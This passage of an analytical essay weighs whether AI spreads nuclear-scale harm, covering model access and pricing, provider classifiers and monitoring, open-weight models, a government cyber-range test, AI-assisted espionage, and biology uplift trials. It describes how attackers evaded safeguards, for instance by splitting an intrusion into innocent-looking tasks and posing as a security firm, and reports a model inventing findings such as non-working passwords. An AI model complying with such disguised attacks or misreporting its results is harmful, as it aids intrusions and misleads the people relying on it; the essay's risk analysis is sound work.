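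Access to a capable AI model can depend on the developer's permission alone. Anthropic's two best models on sale, Fable and Mythos, share the same underlying model and cost the same, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only cyberdefenders and life scientists whom the company has vetted can use Mythos.

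Neither is expensive. Suppose a job requires the model to read two million tokens and write half a million, which is roughly 1.5 million words in and 375,000 out. On either model it costs:

2 × $8 + 0.5 × $40 = $36

In April 2026 Anthropic charged the first users of Claude Mythos Preview $25 and $125 per million tokens, so the same job would have cost $112.50. Within seven months the price fell by about two-thirds, for a newer model. Rivals are cutting prices too. 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to the company's larger GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Heavy users can buy a $500 plan.

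A shortage of chips can limit access even for users who can pay. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only about two weeks because it could not predict demand. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) note in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the White House reportedly held up the release of Mythos to more companies partly because computing power was scarce.

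The main expense in running a large open-weight model is getting enough memory. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so 20 chips could just hold Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights. The model also needs working memory, and the chips usually come in servers of eight, so three servers are a more realistic minimum. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips cost $72 an hour, or $2,880 for a 40-hour week. Compressing the weights to half their size would reduce this to two servers and $48 an hour, but might make the model slightly worse.

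Setting up the servers takes experience, but a hosted model can explain most of the steps. Its provider has no reason to block the question, since ordinary businesses do the same thing. People can instead pay a company that already runs the model. AISI's estimate of $0.28 per hacking task for one of DeepSeek's models suggests this can cost very little.

A model with 30 billion parameters can run on a home computer. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Free programs can install it. If the computer draws one kilowatt and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the model costs 20 cents an hour. But models this small lag furthest behind the most advanced ones.

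A person with a few thousand dollars can afford any of these models except an unreleased one, and most people can learn to use at least a hosted one. Cost and skill are therefore much lower barriers than any in the nuclear case. A model's refusal to help is harder to get past than either.

### What 1.2 billion weekly users can do

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive. Most of them use products much less capable than the company's best. Earlier in 2026, when OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every eighteen users. Codex and ChatGPT Work are agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the September conference, puts their weekly users at over 35 million, about 3 per cent of the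 total. This suggests that most people have not learned to give a model a long task, although many may have no need to.

Far fewer than 1.2 billion people could do serious harm, since that figure includes everyone who asked for a recipe or help with homework. A user who wanted to hurt people might have access only to a weaker model, would face the provider's safeguards, and would still need whatever else the attack required.

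The figure also understates how many people could use a model, because it counts only those who did so in a given week. Hundreds of millions more could open an account immediately. OpenAI's total also excludes other companies' customers and everyone who runs a downloaded model. Nobody counts the people who run downloaded models, so an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would have good reason to use one.

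User numbers therefore show that a lack of money or skill keeps rather few people from using a capable AI model. A dangerous ability may still be harder to get from the model than a recipe, because the provider can let a billion people get the recipe while blocking almost all of them from the dangerous ability.

### How a provider grants and refuses permission

A provider knows little about most of its users. An email address and a bank card don't reveal a person's job, intentions or nationality. This mattered in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, attributes the order to a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a problem that Anthropic described as narrow. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the company's statement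 that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

According to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to apply the restriction to only some users. Fortune (2026) adds that the order would have covered the company's own foreign employees. The suspension lasted 19 days. A government can limit a hosted model to certain users only if the provider can tell users apart.

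The provider can't judge most of its users, so it judges their requests. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add classifiers, the separate filtering programs that Anthropic first used against biological weapons. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

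Filters of this kind are blunt because the same question can be innocent or dangerous depending on who is asking. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model and admitted that this would frustrate people with harmless purposes, so it let researchers and security teams apply for a version without some of the filters. A provider that knows more about its users needs to block fewer questions, but vetting takes time, and a company could hardly vet a billion people.

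Monitoring can reveal misuse that no single request would show, such as a dangerous project split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, logs any human access to it, and says it will use the data only for safety. This is a real drawback for customers with trade secrets. OpenAI announced a different approach in September, which 赛博禅心 says allows safety checks without storing the content. That may be more private, but without stored records it would presumably be harder to connect requests made weeks apart.

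All these safeguards can fail. Anthropic says it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to get round that it can notice and respond before anyone does so on a large scale. In its own tests of hacking ability, which did not include attempts at evasion, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Outsiders paid to look for weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general one, although AISI made some headway in a short test. These results come from the company selling the model, and they describe one model at one time. Later in the year, Anthropic decided that its classifiers were not good enough for its more capable upcoming models.

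### Permission after the weights are public

Someone who downloads a model doesn't need anyone's approval to use it, and attackers can remove its built-in safeguards, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out. A company that rents out chips could in principle ask customers what they run on them, but it has little reason to, and someone who runs a model on a home computer doesn't need such a company.

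Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. This is largely right about hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model can only act effectively before release, by leaving an ability out of the model, as Moonshot tried to do with exploits, or by not publishing it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect governments to set a much higher bar for clearing an open model than a hosted one, because evaluators have to assume that the built-in safeguards will be removed.

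Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can regain limited control over use by adding filters and keeping records. This may deter casual misusers, but determined ones can switch hosts or rent chips and run the model themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the pause on new releases

The closest AI has come to the custody of nuclear weapons is the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave access to cyberdefenders and companies responsible for critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. By then the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, choosing them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

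*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled firms. TechSpot described access to its successor, Mythos 5, as effectively "need-to-know", a phrase used in handling military secrets.

The partners sent requests to a model that stayed under Anthropic's control, and never received its weights. This is a little like NATO's nuclear sharing. The United States keeps bombs at air bases in several European countries, whose own aircraft could drop them in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and only the American president can release them. Anthropic's control was much looser, because its partners could use Mythos daily without asking permission each time, and the company wanted them to use it heavily to repair their software. In June, it also sold the public a model of the same class, with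 filters.

For a few weeks that month, the government decided who could use the most capable models. Greenberg Traurig called the order against Anthropic the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration also blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar fears. It lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. The government had shown that it could close off a hosted model within hours, but it could not have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded.

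In November Anthropic again held back new models. Amodei disclosed that it had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until its classifiers improved, which delayed some launches, though Fable 5.2 stayed on sale. This pause is chiefly about misuse. The company also put off training its next model for at least six weeks, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons were to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

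A pause by one company can't keep a capability out of circulation for long. Amodei observes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival may well offer something similar while Anthropic is still working on its filters. Anthropic can also end the pause at any time. The pause does give Anthropic time to improve its filters, and it gives time to defenders who already have access to stronger models.

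### Public release and the nuclear record

The two experts Gibbons quotes see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. A defender of the comparison could reply that AI companies don't release their strongest work either. At any given time, a few companies hold the most capable models, much as nine governments hold nuclear weapons.

The experts' claim is slightly too strong historically. From the 1950s the United States gave other countries reactors, training and formerly secret information under a programme called Atoms for Peace. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. Suppliers had shared a technology with peaceful and military uses, and a recipient used it to make a weapon. But the suppliers dealt only with governments they could identify, and could cut off fuel and parts afterwards. India's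 test came fourteen years after the reactor started up, whereas people can download an AI model anonymously and use it the same day.

The reply about the strongest models is accurate, and it matters for new abilities. While an ability exists only in unreleased or restricted models, the premise that very many people can use it is false. But a model doesn't have to be the strongest to be dangerous. Bombs built to the standard of 1945 would still destroy cities, and governments have kept even those bombs from everyone else for eight decades. AI companies hold back their newest models, but models close to last year's best are free to download. Since GLM-5.3, downloadable models have had the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

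## What a misuser needs besides the model

The argument's fifth premise is that people can turn access to AI into large-scale harm. A model can supply knowledge and increasingly labour, since an agent can write software or search a network by itself, but it can't supply a laboratory, a centrifuge plant or a kilogram of plutonium. How much a model helps an attacker therefore depends on what else the attack requires. A hacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection, while someone making a biological weapon needs equipment, living material and hands-on skill. Making a nuclear weapon also requires equipment and skill, along with fissile material.

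### Uplift and marginal risk

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio:

uplift = chance of success with the model / chance of success without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio can mislead if someone quotes it without the person's chance without the model. A model that triples that chance from 20 per cent to 60 per cent is far more alarming than one that triples it from one in a million to three in a million.

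Marginal risk is a related idea that applies to society as a whole. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, uses it to mean the risk that open-weight models add to what people could already do with older technology, such as search engines. They want an analyst to name a specific threat, then work out how serious it is without the models and how well existing defences deal with it. The next steps are to look for evidence that the models make the threat worse and to consider how easily the defences could adapt. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. For instance, a study might show that a model gives dangerous instructions but not check whether a textbook gives them too.

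A model can give a misuser a lot of uplift but create little marginal risk. For example, it may help a fraudster write far better emails, but the damage to society is limited if spam filters and banks still stop most of the frauds.

The choice of baseline can also hide a real increase. If each new model raises an attacker's chances by 30 per cent over the previous one, every release looks like a small addition, but five releases multiply the chances by 1.3^5, or about 3.7. A developer deciding whether to publish a new model can reasonably compare it with models people already have, but anyone asking whether AI has made misuse easier should compare it with having no AI at all, as the main biology trials do.

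### Breaking into a well-defended network

Hacking has the smallest physical requirements, so the model's own ability matters most there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. In earlier simulations, which AISI calls cyber ranges, its staff had left a weak path for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

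The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

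| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs are not many, but luck is unlikely to explain twelve successes in a row, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would solve the range that many times in a row only about one time in twenty. Progress was also quick, as Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

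*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several caveats that AISI attached to the result. The models ran without the safeguards that public users face. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models pass off their connections as internal, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

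The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these conditions. The NCSC says that today's AI-driven attacks are noisy on a network and easy to detect, so a good security team might well notice one within fifteen hours. Many smaller organisations have no such team. AISI also thinks the models could have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them. The test shows what the models were able to do, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

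OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify. Those results support the second criterion much better than the first, because one simulated network can't represent many real ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, offers broader evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges that use real systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

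The public gets these models only with safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. These safeguards matter less over time because open-weight models can be run without any of OpenAI's precautions. If those models stay about half a year behind in hacking, somebody could download one with GPT-6.2 Astra's ability around the middle of 2027.

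### What AI has done in real attacks

The best-documented case is a spying operation that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a group backed by the Chinese state. In September 2025 the company noticed that the group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, closed the accounts over the next ten days and warned the organisations affected.

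People in the group picked the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They also posed to Claude as employees of a cybersecurity firm testing a client's defences. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Most of the tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can obtain.

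If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check everything. The percentages are Anthropic's estimates, and the company could see only the activity on its own service.

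A state intelligence service could have broken into some of these organisations anyway, so the model mainly saved the attackers time and labour. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups might now be able to attempt attacks on this scale. The case is weak evidence for that, because the attackers were well funded and professionally organised, and designing the system that directed the model took skill.

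Anthropic's later reports are more relevant to amateurs. The company examined 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised the models' work, rather than in technical skill. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that these included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. It summarises the report as finding that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

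That conclusion is stronger than a collection of cases can support. Anthropic said, in a passage that WDBO quotes, that it chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". Its records also leave out attackers it never caught and those who use other companies' models. The undergraduates do support the narrower but still worrying claim that people outside an intelligence service can now attempt work that used to require one.

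The NCSC, which sees attacks from the victims' side, changed its account during the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers were using free programs, originally written to test defences, that direct AI models through a whole intrusion. They ran these programs on cheap open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One of the programs was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

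The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Intruders could always find an unprotected system or a forgotten key, but they now do so in minutes instead of years. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC's annual review, similarly predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want. Even if a competent person could have carried out any single attack before, AI still adds risk, since many organisations had been safe only because nobody had looked for their mistakes.

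### How much of the Binance theft to blame on AI

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quotes a commentator, Eric Schiffer, who saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports an interview in which Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is "making hacking so much easier now".

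Binance's investigation described months of preparation by the thieves, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees for "vibe coding", or letting an AI tool write software with little checking. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

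Segal's account fits the published facts better than Schiffer's or Zhao's. Zhao also had an obvious reason to blame stronger attackers everywhere rather than carelessness at his company. The suspects are North Korean hackers who were already very good at robbing exchanges, having stolen about $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025. But Segal can't rule out that the thieves also used AI privately, to write convincing messages or study Binance's software, because investigators rarely get to examine a thief's computers.

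A count of "AI-aided attacks" will therefore mix very different cases, such as a model that broke into a network by itself, a thief who used AI to translate a letter, and a victim whose own AI tool failed. The size of the loss also doesn't show how much AI was responsible for it. Estimating that would require knowing whether the same thieves would have succeeded without AI, and for a single crime there is usually no way to find out.

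### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can test this by giving some people a model and others only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 could search the web and watch videos but not use AI.

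The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless material in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI models. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

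The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group usually did slightly better on the other measures. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. People with AI also tended to get further through a task even when they didn't finish it.

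Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or doubled it. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The low completion rate made the trial much less sensitive than its designers had wanted. They had assumed that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore means that AI did not transform beginners' abilities, but it does not prove that AI gave them no help.

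How people used the models helps explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but on one involving genetic sequences they often made errors a beginner couldn't recognise. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since someone learning to make a movement or judge how something looks may get more from watching a person than from reading a description.

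Less reassuringly, more than half of the people without a mentor managed to grow cells using only the internet, though the researchers had expected this to be hard for them. Part of the skill that specialists consider tacit may be easier to pick up than they think, with or without AI.

Conditions in the trial also differed from those of a real attempt. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, dividing it into separate tasks, and not asking anyone to turn the product into a weapon. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work outside fixed hours, and have some training. Hong and colleagues think experts may benefit more from AI than beginners, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Above all, the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier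 models could do, and by December 2026 developers had released several generations of better ones.

### Tests on a computer and developers' estimates

AI helps beginners much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on biology questions and computer exercises. It reported that novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate overall. This figure appears to be a ratio of odds, because accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. Novices with AI often came close to human experts or did better.

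AI companies run similar tests before they release a model. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The table shows these results alongside those of the laboratory trial.

| Trial | What people had to do | Without AI | With AI |
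|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete the central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Grow cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answer questions about practical virology | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answer questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
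| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Write a plan | 25% | 63% |

The laboratory percentages are the share of people who succeeded and the others are average scores, so they are only roughly comparable. AI multiplied scores on written tests by 2.5 to 5.5, but made little measurable difference in the laboratory. A person who wants to cause an outbreak has to do both kinds of work, so a written test alone will overstate how much closer AI brings them.

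Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial used models from the same period, and its range for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

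These companies know their models better than outsiders do, and they can test versions without safeguards. But they can gain from a high estimate, which makes the product look powerful and the company responsible, or from a low one, which saves the cost of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the AI companies founded, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, however, and the researchers had published their main measure in advance.

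The best evidence on biology is well over a year old, and AISI's hacking results changed completely in eight months, so researchers should repeat the laboratory trial with current models. Laboratory results may improve more slowly than hacking results because they also depend on the person's manual skill, which has not improved.

There has been no comparable public laboratory trial for chemical weapons. The evidence is mostly historical, and the main case is Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, its own facilities and trained scientists. Its impure sarin killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway, far fewer than the group might have expected in a crowded underground system.

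### AI and a secret nuclear programme

Design was never the main obstacle for a state seeking a nuclear weapon, as the Nth Country Experiment suggested. So although AI models are better at explaining physics than at laboratory work, they would not necessarily help more with a nuclear weapon than with a biological one. If a model had done all of Los Alamos's work for free, 96 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost would have remained. Whatever advice a model gives, making weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium requires an enrichment plant.

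AI might matter more to a group that had already stolen fissile material. It is hard to say how much more, because experts disagreed about such a group's chances of building a weapon even before capable models existed. Guarding the material protects against groups with or without AI.

Most states, by contrast, could probably produce fissile material if they chose to and were left alone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) worry that AI could help them do it undetected. Inspectors and intelligence agencies look mainly for the production of fissile material, which usually requires large facilities and can release detectable traces. Assembling the weapon afterward can take place in small buildings and is much harder to observe. They fear that AI will do the work of scarce specialists and, together with advanced manufacturing such as 3D printing,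 let a state make more of its own equipment. The state would then have fewer suspicious purchases and a smaller site to hide.

One prediction is that commercial pressure will make AI models able to help build a bomb without anyone intending it. Hardly any customer wants that help, but AI companies want models that are good at mathematics, coding and science in general, and some of that ability carries over to bomb-making.

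AI also helps the people who are looking. It can search satellite pictures for signs of construction and trade records for illicit purchases. Allison and Herzog represent the contest with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a state's ability to evade detection at time t, and D is everyone else's ability to detect it. The index is P minus D. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, because companies keep improving AI. D rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve inspections after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If the index becomes positive, a state is more likely to hide successfully than to be caught.

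How soon P catches up with D depends heavily on P's growth rate. Suppose P follows such a curve towards a ceiling of 100, and D stays at 50. P catches up after about 3.5 years if its initial growth constant is 0.4 a year, and after about 7 years if it is 0.2. If D jumps to 70 in the meantime, catching up takes about 5.6 and 11 years instead. None of these numbers comes from measurement. Allison and Herzog say that their index is meant to organise thinking and can't predict anything, and its starting values express a common view that detectors are ahead today.

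Kemp thinks a secret centrifuge plant is already extremely hard to find. If he is right, there is less detection for AI to help evade, so AI adds less risk. Allison and Herzog discuss a more optimistic argument by the scholar Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they did with older ones. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most states will have people who know how to use it.

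That reply is convincing about access to skilled people but less so about how governments manage weapons programmes. Hussein Kamel could have learned from a good model that his deadline for Iraq's first centrifuge was hopeless, but his own engineer already knew that and was too frightened to tell him. AI may help a competent state shorten and conceal its programme, but it seems less likely to make an incompetent state's programme succeed.

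### Weapons whose main cost is expertise

The online article *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI makes expertise cheaper, so it will do most to spread weapons that are expensive mainly because of the expertise they require, rather than the materials and industry. The article ranks hacking as the most dependent on expertise, with biological weapons close behind because a group could afford the laboratory. It places nuclear weapons at the other end, because advice can't remove the costs of enrichment and manufacturing. Since AI keeps getting cheaper, the article predicts that dangerous abilities will spread unless governments intervene.

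A formula makes the reasoning clearer. If expertise is a share s of a weapon's cost, and AI makes expertise k times cheaper, then:

new cost / old cost = (1 − s) + s/k

| Share of cost that is expertise | Cost left if expertise is ten times cheaper | Cost left if expertise is free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |

If expertise became ten times cheaper, the cost of the weapon in the first row would barely change, while the cost of the weapon in the last row would fall by about 80%. Judging by the Manhattan Project's accounts, nuclear weapons belong near the top of the table, although running the project's factories also took expertise.

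The argument fits the evidence on hacking and nuclear weapons well. It is weaker on biology, because it depends on a model being able to supply all the expertise a person needs. In the laboratory trial, people had expert-level advice available for eight weeks and still mostly failed. Today's models make expertise easier to get only when it can be put into words or pictures, and the rest still takes practice.

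*AI and Cheap Weapons* uses Aum Shinrikyo as its main example. The cult's biological attacks failed because it did not understand what it was growing, and the article claims that with technical assistance its weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". Better advice might well have made them deadlier, but an increase of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, would have meant over a million deaths in the subway attack. The claim also assumes that a secretive, hurried organisation would have asked the right questions and carried out the answers properly. Aum already employed scientists and still made basic mistakes.

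Later parts of the article discuss weapons that nobody has built, such as swarms of insect-sized drones. These might eventually matter more than any existing weapon, but there are no recorded attempts or trials to learn from, so any estimate of how much a model would help someone build or use them is guesswork.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Some people reject the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology. Michael Horowitz, whose work on the spread of military innovations includes nuclear weapons, wrote in 2018 that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a weapon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the customer will use it for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the customer does afterwards.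 They conclude that the best place to stop many kinds of misuse is where the email is received or the money is transferred.

The objection is right that a model is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. This helps explain why an attack depends so much on the other things it requires. A bomb factory uses electricity too, but its electricity supply is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

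*AI and Cheap Weapons* accepts most of this but, like Allison and Herzog, expects that companies trying only to make models more useful will also make them more dangerous. A technology with thousands of good uses can still make one terrible act much easier, so calling AI general-purpose doesn't answer this concern.

The comparison with electricity fits some forms of misuse better than others. It works for a model that explains a chemistry textbook, because people still have to do nearly everything themselves. It works much less well for GPT-6.2 Astra, which received a goal in AISI's test and carried out the entire intrusion over fifteen hours. Astra is still a general-purpose product, but in that attack it did the attacker's work as well as serving as a tool.

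## Who could cause harm, and how much

The conclusion that more people could cause harm on a nuclear scale is about both the number of people and the size of the harm, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of attack. AI has helped more people attempt serious hacking, which rarely kills anyone. A pandemic could kill far more people than a single nuclear weapon, but nobody has shown that AI would enable many people to cause one.

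### The scale of a single event

Estimates of how many people the Hiroshima bomb had killed by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000. States later built much larger weapons. Castle Bravo, which the United States tested in 1954, exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts this at about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A blast 1,000 times as powerful flattens only about 100 times the area, so Castle Bravo would not have killed 1,000 times as many people in a city. A terrorist group's crude bomb would probably be no more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

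People usually measure the harm from cyberattacks in money. NotPetya, among the most expensive so far, cost about $10 billion. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the carmaker about £196 million directly. The NCSC thinks the attack helped hold Britain's economic growth to 0.1 per cent that quarter. Malicious hacking costs British organisations an estimated £14.7 billion a year in total.

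An attack on a power grid could kill people. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked. The February 2021 winter storm in Texas gives some idea of the possible toll. It cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. A longer failure across a whole country could kill many more, but no known cyberattack has come close to causing one.

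Pandemics have killed far more people than biological attacks have. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person as influenza does. Amodei believes that some biological agents could kill millions if somebody made a determined effort to spread them as widely as possible, though no attacker has yet done this.

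If "such harm" means deaths on a nuclear scale, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on biology, where the laboratory evidence that AI helps people cause harm is weakest. Hacking is enough to support the argument if the phrase means serious and widespread damage, and the evidence that AI helps with hacking is much better.

### What each kind of attacker could do

| Attacker | With nuclear weapons | With AI | What holds them back |
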